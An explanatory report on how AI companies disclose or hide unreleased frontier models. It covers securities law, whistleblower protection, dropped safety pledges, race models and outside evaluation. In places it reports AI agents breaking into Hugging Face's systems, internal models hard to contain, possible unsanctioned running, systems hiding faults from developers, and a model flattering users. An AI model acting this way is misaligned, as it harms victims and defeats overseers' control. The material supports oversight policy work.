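Building an AGI is not on the list of events that a company must announce within four days. In its next quarterly report, the company would have to discuss known trends likely to affect its finances, so an AGI about to transform its sales would probably come up in some form. If the company used the AGI only for research and expected no effect on revenue for years, it could plausibly say very little.

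A company or executive who knows an important secret generally can't buy or sell the company's shares without disclosing it. This gives a company that needs money a strong reason to be open. Anthropic may not need more money for some time. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and commitments of $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

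The rules on computer security also leave a gap. A listed company has to announce a material attack that endangers its own systems or data, so it would probably have to disclose the theft of its best model's weights. That rule would not clearly apply if the company's model broke into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, though the public might care more about such a break-in than about the theft.

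Investors want to know what could change the value of their shares, while the public wants to know what could hurt people. These overlap when an accident would lead to lawsuits or lost customers. The State of AI, a news aggregator, argues that disclosure rules assume the worst outcome is financial, and so have no settled way to handle the risk of human extinction. An investor who has accepted a small chance of losing everything may not ask for more detail. Neighbours of a data centre, or people in another country, never accepted the risk and get nothing in return.

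A prospectus also need not include the information needed to judge a company's commitment to safety. Anthropic did not say how much it spends on safety research, but in September it separately disclosed that safety took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one sample week in July. Investors can manage without that figure, but it helps show whether safety work is keeping up.

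### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI filed its own draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026 but has not yet sold shares to the public. In late September, Altman signalled that OpenAI would not go ahead while safety risks were growing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Greg Brockman believes the company could be ready by 2027, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

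The public has no right to read the draft until OpenAI approaches a road show. Private investors can still ask for information. In October 2026, while OpenAI was raising money, a source told Reuters what the company had told investors about its revenue since the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI declined to comment. An investor considering a very large sum might also learn about unreleased models under a confidentiality agreement.

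Altman's reason for waiting to take OpenAI public is understandable, since a public company faces pressure to meet financial targets every quarter. But waiting in order to protect safety also postpones when OpenAI must publish a list of its risks and can face penalties for misleading investors about them.

### Staff who speak up

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the agreement also forbade them to mention it, and that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to take back shares, although Vox found his signature on company documents that allowed the company to do this. OpenAI then released former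 employees from the agreements and said it would not take back anyone's shares.

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously. The signatories argued that laws protecting whistleblowers were inadequate because they mostly covered illegal acts, and many dangers of AI were not illegal. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. If no such process existed, they thought staff should be free to go public.

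Companies could reasonably object to that last demand, because an employee might misjudge a danger or publish details that helped an attacker. The letter accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and use a proper internal process once one existed. But a process run by the company is of limited use when the complaint is about the company's leaders.

California's SB 53 gave some of these employees legal protection from January 2026. It covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. They must pass the reports on to directors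 every quarter, which gives the board a source of information the chief executive doesn't control.

SB 53 does not protect an engineer who comes across a dangerous model but has no responsibility for safety, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to officials. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes to the press, so the people who spoke to Axios in November 2026 about unreleased models could not have relied on it for those conversations. This may help explain why they stayed anonymous.

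A bill in Congress would protect more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports to officials or Congress about a serious danger to public safety, even if the company had broken no law. Employees could not sign these rights away. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

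Some employees speak under their own names anyway. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, publicly estimated a more than 10% chance that AI could kill humans within the next decade. This suggests that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of public disagreement. But he was giving an opinion, without having to reveal anything about an unreleased model. An employee who described one would take a much greater legal risk.

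### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can also bind itself by promising to stop if a model becomes too dangerous. Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023 in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe the company's commitment to pause development if those safeguards were not ready.

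Anthropic removed this commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish a plan for safety work and report regularly on risk.

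Anthropic's argument is plausible. A company that stopped while others continued would lose customers and influence, and might prevent little harm. But the same was true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Such a promise is also supposed to withstand competition, so it is worth much less if the company can drop it when competition becomes intense.

The new policy took effect on the day Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so people debating the change in February did not know how capable a model the company already had. The timing does not show that the model caused the change.

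Anthropic had dropped an earlier promise too. In 2023 it said it would define the fourth level of its safety system before it had a model that needed the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company had dropped this requirement by the time it released Claude Opus 4, its first model at the third level, in May 2025. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked and that the policy still contained thresholds for the fourth. A marked-up copy on its website showed the change, but the main list of revisions did not mention it.

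Anthropic's governance did not prevent the company from removing the pledge. The policy then in force required the board to approve changes after consulting the trust. Neither is known to have objected, possibly because they found the argument convincing. By 8 July the policy had reached version 3.4, after four revisions in less than five months.

Anthropic's old policy required it to pause if it reached a threshold without the required safeguards. It had no such automatic duty when it decided in November to treat the threshold for faster research as met. Playtech reports that the company now has to consider measures such as closer monitoring of its models and stronger computer security. Whether it should also pause depends partly on whether it is far enough ahead of its competitors, which it can't reliably judge while they also keep their best models secret.

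## When is secrecy justified?

If developers knew more about one another's unreleased models, a careful developer might learn it had time to pause, but others might hurry to catch up. Defenders of secrecy worry mostly about competitors, thieves and criminals, while critics want the public and outside scientists to know more. A company can therefore meet many of both sides' demands by sharing information with some people but not others.

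### Reasons to keep quiet

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the weights of a dangerous model. METR points out that training a model is harder to undo than releasing it. A company can withdraw a model from sale or tell its staff to stop using it, but a thief can take the weights as long as the company stores them.

A company also has reason to limit who uses a model, to make it harder for competitors to train their own models on its answers. It can still announce that the model exists, because an announcement gives competitors few answers to train on.

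Some AI abilities are dangerous to advertise before anyone has a defence against them. People who find a serious flaw in software often tell its maker first and allow time for a fix before making the flaw public. METR thinks companies could disclose dangerous AI abilities in a similar way. The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview roughly followed this pattern, since organisations that maintain important software got access before ordinary customers.

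The comparison works less well for biology, where a defence may take years to develop. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* (2025) argues that if a model can explain new routes to biological weapons, biosecurity experts and officials must hear about it immediately. This is compatible with METR's view, because a company can warn them without publishing the routes.

Companies also have ordinary trade secrets. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom set out the usual economic argument that a company has less reason to pay for research if everyone can use the results for free. He noted that some incentives would remain, because copying an idea takes time, which gives its inventor a head start, and because researchers like to work for employers who let them publish. He could not say whether a general rule in favour of openness would speed up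 progress or slow it down. The economic argument is about methods, so it gives a company little reason to hide an accident.

### The racing model

The remaining argument for secrecy is that news of a breakthrough makes rivals rush and neglect safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this risk.

In one model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

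Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by cutting safety.

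Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing its own safety level alone. With n teams, the result depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose a safety level of µ/(en).
- If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(en − e + 1). Weak teams take more risks because they would otherwise probably lose.
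- If every team knows every capability, the leader chooses Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team.

In each case the level can't go above 1. To illustrate the last formula, suppose e = 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by going just below 0.2. The rival would accept a 20% chance of success because it gets nothing if it loses. The leader therefore cuts its own safety to 0.3, at which point the rival could win only by taking no precautions at all. The leader then wins the race, with a 70% chance of disaster.

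The table uses the model's formulas to work out the chance of disaster in four cases.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row, but a company can't create it by keeping secrets, because it would still know how capable its own model is. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real teams were close to complete ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now test their models constantly, so that description fits them poorly.

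The realistic comparison is between the last two columns, which show that secrecy doesn't always reduce the risk. It lowers the risk from 42% to 33% in the first row and makes almost no difference in the second and fourth. In the third row, where the rivals are less hostile, secrecy raises the risk from 42% to 56%. A team that is comfortably ahead can take full precautions if it knows about its lead, but it may cut safety unnecessarily if it can't see its rivals' progress.

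Nobody has measured e or µ for OpenAI and Anthropic, so these percentages only illustrate the mechanism. The model also does not let the teams negotiate. Armstrong and his co-authors suggest that agreements could move teams away from a dangerous equilibrium, and they note that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### Bostrom on different kinds of openness

Bostrom also worried that if companies shared their methods and code, the race would become closer. A less careful team could then overtake the leader if the leader paused for safety work, or if a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

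But Bostrom thought that openness would also reduce the chance of one small group monopolising AI, and that outsiders could improve safety. People can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its capabilities, because they get more objective feedback on its capabilities. Outside researchers might also care more about safety than the company's staff, whose careers depend on a successful product.

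He therefore judged each kind of information separately. Openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good", provided it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about a company's goals and governance. Sharing research methods was probably good in 2017 but could become dangerous as advanced AI got closer. A company could start open and become secretive later, but its early openness would then not be a reliable promise to share the benefits.

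He was undecided about whether companies should disclose what their AI systems can do. If people knew, they could prepare and governments could intervene in time, but disclosure might also intensify the race. Unfortunately, this information matters more than any other when a company has an unreleased AGI.

### The case against a secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who refused to sign OpenAI's agreement never to criticise the company, has a much firmer view. He argues in AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) that a company with an AGI would try to keep it secret for months while using it to build stronger systems. He guessed that the public usually heard about new frontier abilities three to nine months after they first existed. The gap for Mythos Preview was much shorter, at 30 days, although a leak ended it early.

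During those months, perhaps a few dozen people would be responsible for finding out whether the AGI was safe. An equally small group of company leaders and government officials would read their reports and decide what to do. They might have to decide whether to spend months retraining the system so researchers could follow its thinking, or they might have to decide whom it should obey if the company and the government disagreed. Kokotajlo expects these people to be biased because they will want to believe they haven't taken enormous risks.

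The developers' mistakes could be hard to correct. Most faults in an AI system are visible once someone looks for them, but a system with the wrong goals might try to hide them from its developers. Kokotajlo thinks one such failure could be catastrophic if the system were more capable than the developers and had wide access to the company's computers.

Kokotajlo compares the situation to the Manhattan Project, where some physicists feared that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it wouldn't. He expects equally serious arguments about AGI, but with more speculation and fewer calculations.

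He also expects the company to tell the White House, partly out of self-interest. A president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, but one who already knew might regard the whistleblower as a traitor. A company could therefore inform the government and still escape scrutiny, depending on whom it told.

Kokotajlo would still keep the weights secret. Once a company's best internal models pass certain tests, he wants the company to publish their scores and a safety case, a written argument for why a system is safe. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to the models that staff use, and employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. He is more confident in his argument against secrecy than in these measures.

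METR adds that people need to know what AI can do in order to protect themselves. It gives the example of an internal image generator that can produce a realistic photograph of anything. People who don't know it exists won't know to be suspicious of photographs, so someone who misuses it can deceive them more easily. METR asks companies to test for dangerous abilities before staff use a model widely, and to publish their rules for deciding when to train a more powerful one.

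### How the two sides answer each other

Kokotajlo used to think that announcing a breakthrough would make competitors race harder, but he now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. OpenAI says it took up the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that others were close to a solution, so news of rivals can at least change what a company works on. The account doesn't show that OpenAI worked faster overall or took less care.

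He also expects the Chinese government to learn about an American AGI through spying, just as the Soviet Union learned about the atomic bomb while most of Congress knew nothing. If so, secrecy would mainly keep the public uninformed. This is a good answer to fears about a rival state, but secrecy might work better against criminals, who have no comparable intelligence service.

His plan for 10,000 outside researchers is easier to criticize, because one of them might misuse the model or copy its answers for a competitor. It also looks riskier now than it did in 2025, since Mills reports that the newest internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic have been difficult or impossible to contain in some tests. A few hundred vetted researchers would be safer and would still include people whose income doesn't depend on the company.

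According to Mills, some people would prefer that companies keep their most capable models internal and give customers only products for particular fields, such as science or office work. This would limit access, but the companies could still tell the public what the models can do.

Transformer supports the case for outside experts by citing an update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI's own tests missed the problem, and Transformer says outsiders might have caught it. That is fair, but they would probably have needed to try the model themselves, because a report on OpenAI's tests would not have mentioned a problem those tests missed.

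A LessWrong commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubts that publicity would spread power more widely. The commenter expects that if a company revealed its AGI work and tried to let everyone vote on the AGI's goals, either the government would take over or the vote would produce a more or less random result. Kokotajlo accepts that the same few people would still make the decisions, but he hopes they would hear from a wider range of critics and find it harder to seize power unnoticed.

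### The disclosure scheme of Charnock and colleagues

To act on these arguments, a company needs to know which facts to disclose. Charnock and colleagues sort information about internal models into four categories and suggest a way to reduce the risk of disclosing each.

| Category | Examples | Benefit of disclosure | Risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; how internal models differ from released ones | Outsiders can notice a sudden jump in ability | Competitors learn the company's strategy and may speed up | Tell regulators first and the public after a short delay; summarise figures on computing power |
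| Usage | The tasks a model does; how long it works without human direction | Outsiders can estimate how serious an accident might be | Competitors learn working methods; critics may object to how much freedom the model has | Publish a general summary and give trusted outsiders the details |
| Safeguards | Monitoring; attempts to defeat it; tests for deception | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the model itself, could use the details | Publish a redacted version and share the full one through secure channels |
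| Governance | Banned uses; who has access; how staff report problems | Outsiders can judge who controls the model and how carefully | The company may look bad, or avoid examining itself too closely | Publish a summary and allow confidential reviews |

Among safeguards, Charnock and colleagues distinguish between training a model to behave well and catching it when it doesn't. A company can usually explain how it trains for good behaviour without helping an attacker, but describing exactly what its monitoring software looks for is much more sensitive.

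They name four disclosures that would do a lot of good with few drawbacks. A company would say which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it would respond to them, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, and what safeguards it uses. It would also say what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how that review works.

They prefer a separate regular report to an extra chapter in a system card, because a company may use a model for research long before it has anything to release. Most of the work would come at the start, when the company had to list all its internal models and set up the process.

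The scheme is most convincing where disclosure could help an attacker or a competitor, and less convincing where the risk is embarrassment. A confidential review might encourage a company to be honest about a weak procedure, but the people in danger would not learn about the weakness. Companies might also use one another's reports as an excuse, by pointing to a competitor with even weaker rules. And a company could understate the danger, so someone would need to verify what it reports.

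### Claude Mythos Preview before its release

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful test of the scheme because Anthropic later published so much about it. In March 2026, its staff were using the model but the public had not yet heard of it. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the information at that point.

| Category | Public | Regulator or trusted evaluator | Only inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
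| Capabilities | That the model exists, and that it is much better at hacking than Claude Opus 4.6 | Test scores, with examples of what it can break into | Weights and training methods |
| Usage | The kinds of work it does for staff | How long it works alone; how much of its work people review | The details of research projects |
| Safeguards | That Anthropic monitors the model, and in general how | Results of attempts to defeat the monitoring | Passwords, and the exact settings of the monitoring software |
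| Governance | That the model passed a 24-hour review before wide use; what staff may not do with it | Incidents; how many employees have access, and at what level | Names of individual employees |

Mythos Preview found flaws in other companies' software. They don't belong in any of these columns, because Anthropic had to tell the software's makers about the flaws but tell as few other people as possible until the makers had fixed them.

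Anthropic had published many of the items in the public column by 7 April, including the 24-hour review and the improvement in hacking. So for this model, the question is mostly when to disclose. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that the public should hear about abilities closer to when a company notices them.

Anthropic had some good reasons to delay a detailed announcement. Staff had only an early version of the model on 24 February, so the company could not have published final test scores. Thieves would also have learned that the weights were worth stealing before partners could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. But neither is a good reason to withhold a short public notice that staff were using a more capable model.

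### OpenAI's pretraining figures

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that on 22 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed figures that developers usually guard as trade secrets. They show how much its models have improved at pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that developers use this measure of improvement to agree on common limits.

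A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates a probability for each possible next token. Its log-perplexity over a text of N tokens is:

−(1/N) × the sum of log p

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a collection of OpenAI's own code that the company had kept out of training. If the score uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37%. A recent model scored about 0.76, which corresponds to about 47%.

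Pachocki says that the model at 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, even though that improvement sounds small. He expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he doesn't know what they will be. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the recent pace, compared with nearly three years at the old one.

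Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to AI that helps with research. The published graph has 13 models, including one internal model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi also lists GPT-6.2, the version number that users of OpenAI's programming tool had noticed in their statistics that autumn.

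Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He wants developers to choose a score that none will exceed until they can monitor AI systems better. For example, they might first need a replacement for monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning, which is becoming less reliable.

He acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare because they use different test texts, and that the score misses improvements made after pretraining. According to thezvi, the score barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's products improved a great deal. A limit based on this score alone would have missed most of that progress.

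Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for publishing the figures and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote METR's analysis, hoped other companies would follow. Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might result from how OpenAI measured it, which thezvi doubted but did not rule out. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind said a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

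Microsoft published a score of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base. The comparison with OpenAI's models is unusually direct because Microsoft has access to the same test data and divides text into tokens the same way. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said other companies might have to report bits per byte, a measure that doesn't depend on how a model divides text. They would also need a shared test set.

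Anthropic may have legal reasons to wait before releasing its figures. thezvi notes that, after its share sale, the company is restricted in what it can say until 14 December, and that investors could ask why an important figure was missing from the prospectus. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin argues that the figures can't be very commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. But OpenAI's graph showed rapid improvement, and a company that had fallen behind would find it harder to publish one.

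PYMNTS points out that Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date for agreeing on one. Until developers agree on a limit, the figures are mostly a way for OpenAI's rivals to learn how fast it is improving. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, that kind of knowledge is most dangerous when the teams are bitter rivals and have no agreement.

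## How can outsiders check a system they cannot use?

A company that reports on its own unreleased model can leave out whatever it likes, and readers can't try the model to find out what is missing. They need someone they trust to examine it inside the company. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit evaluator METR examine AI systems that their staff were using. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the fullest public example so far of an outside check on unreleased models.

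### How METR made the Frontier Risk Report

The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before answering, which developers often hide from customers. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and supervised them, and how fast AI was progressing.

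METR added its own evidence. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR also studied incidents from published system cards and others that the companies had reported to it privately.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could reveal, and METR released a single public report on 19 May, according to METR's *Featured Research*. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They saw a draft a week before the planned release date, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

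METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running without permission on a small scale, but could not have withstood a determined effort to shut them down.

METR also published a statement that, except where the report noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can learn from such a statement whether the hidden evidence matters without seeing it. But METR judged what was important, and it admits that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

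### What the procedure can establish

METR assessed whole companies over a fixed period, so it could examine models that had no release date. Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview in the second week of that period, a month before the public heard of it. Regular assessments could examine models while only company staff are using them, and METR tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

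The public still had to wait. METR published 64 days after the window closed, and by then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview itself.

METR also relied on each company to identify its most capable model. If only a few managers had known about a secret AGI, they could have handed over the company's second-best model instead. METR asked about internal use and the pace of research, so the managers would have had to falsify those answers too. This would have made the deception harder, but METR could not have ruled it out.

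METR also studied a fairly narrow question, whether agents might escape their developers' control. It did not try to determine whether any of the models was AGI or what an executive might do with one. Because it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, readers can't use the report to tell which was ahead.

xAI did not take part, although it has given METR access for other work. No Chinese developer took part either. METR let companies withdraw silently at any time before they approved the use of their information, so outsiders can't tell whether a fifth company joined and then dropped out. A company that refuses faces no penalty, and one that withdraws is spared even the embarrassment. METR may have needed this rule to persuade four competitors to join, but it suits a company with something alarming to hide. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust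 accountability".

METR also reviews risk reports that companies write about themselves. On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of what Anthropic's February report said about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report as the two had discussed. Such a review can improve what a company publishes, but the company chooses the subject, and the text METR reviewed did not cover Mythos Preview.

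### Testing by governments

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2023. Its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

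Government testers have some advantages over nonprofit ones. They can consult colleagues who know classified details about weapons and cyberattacks, and taxpayers pay their salaries. But a government may want to use a powerful model for defence or intelligence, so it may not tell the public what it finds, even if it is independent of the company.

The public sometimes learns the results of outside tests only from the company, as it did when Anthropic reported the British tests of Mythos 5 in its system card. The public knows little about the American review of GPT-6 Astra, which Greg Brockman declined to explain.

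Neither institute is known to have the legal power to demand a model that a company wants to keep to itself. The voluntary American reviews take place before a broad release, so a company that never plans one has no obvious point at which to offer its model for review. The American government could try to force disclosure under the Defense Production Act, but officials would first have to suspect that the company had something to disclose.

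### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two were from METR and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, was from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

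The investigators had so much material that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concludes that the study was not exactly complete. That criticism is fair, but the three investigators published more about the behaviour of the agents they studied than any outsider could have learned from OpenAI's products.

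An incident gives investigators a definite event to explain. In this case the victim also had its own records, which makes it harder for a developer to give a misleading account. But the investigation starts after the damage, and it can't start at all if nobody notices the incident.

METR had published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, two weeks after the attack. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR wants investigators to read transcripts of what the agents did, interview employees and study how training might have encouraged the behaviour. By early October METR was also investigating Anthropic's breaches.

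Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release would not have prevented the attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators need to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo hoped to do this work itself, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

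### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's programme started first, and the company announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators would see that information and publish their conclusions.

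Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require "narrowly defined redactions", and METR can object to these in public without revealing the redacted content. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

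Other evaluators get less access than METR, which has the highest of the three levels Anthropic plans. At the lowest level, evaluators study a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

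Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work, and Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

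METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks after Anthropic's announcement and examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

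This assessment covered the subject that matters most if one company is pulling ahead. It appeared five days before Anthropic told investors that it was treating its threshold for faster research as met. Readers got the judgement of people who had seen the evidence but could not check their reasoning. The redactions are understandable if one accepts Anthropic's argument about competitors, but they also mean that the public is likely to see less evidence as the acceleration increases.

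### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI took longer and offered less. In September it published principles for outside assessors, including time to fix any problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). In October it dismissed three employees. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this and said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. Either way, other staff may now be more reluctant to talk to evaluators.

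On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They would get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo can explain publicly what limited its work, but it can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

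OpenAI has a list of employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else makes contact, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), which carries an NPR report. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

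Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives more explicit terms. From early December, Transluce's staff get six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can request more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will report its requests and any refusals. But Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. It can give its complete findings only to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's foundation, which can halt a release. If OpenAI had an unreleased AGI, the public would therefore not learn Transluce's findings about it unless the committee or OpenAI disclosed them.

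METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Its six weeks will end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest, and Apollo's four months will end in mid-March at the earliest.

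### What makes an audit credible

These arrangements differ so much that readers learn very little from the word "independent". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight principles for such audits. It recommends that outside experts verify a developer's safety and security claims, using deep but secure access to non-public information, and that audits cover the whole company, including its internal use of AI. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits.

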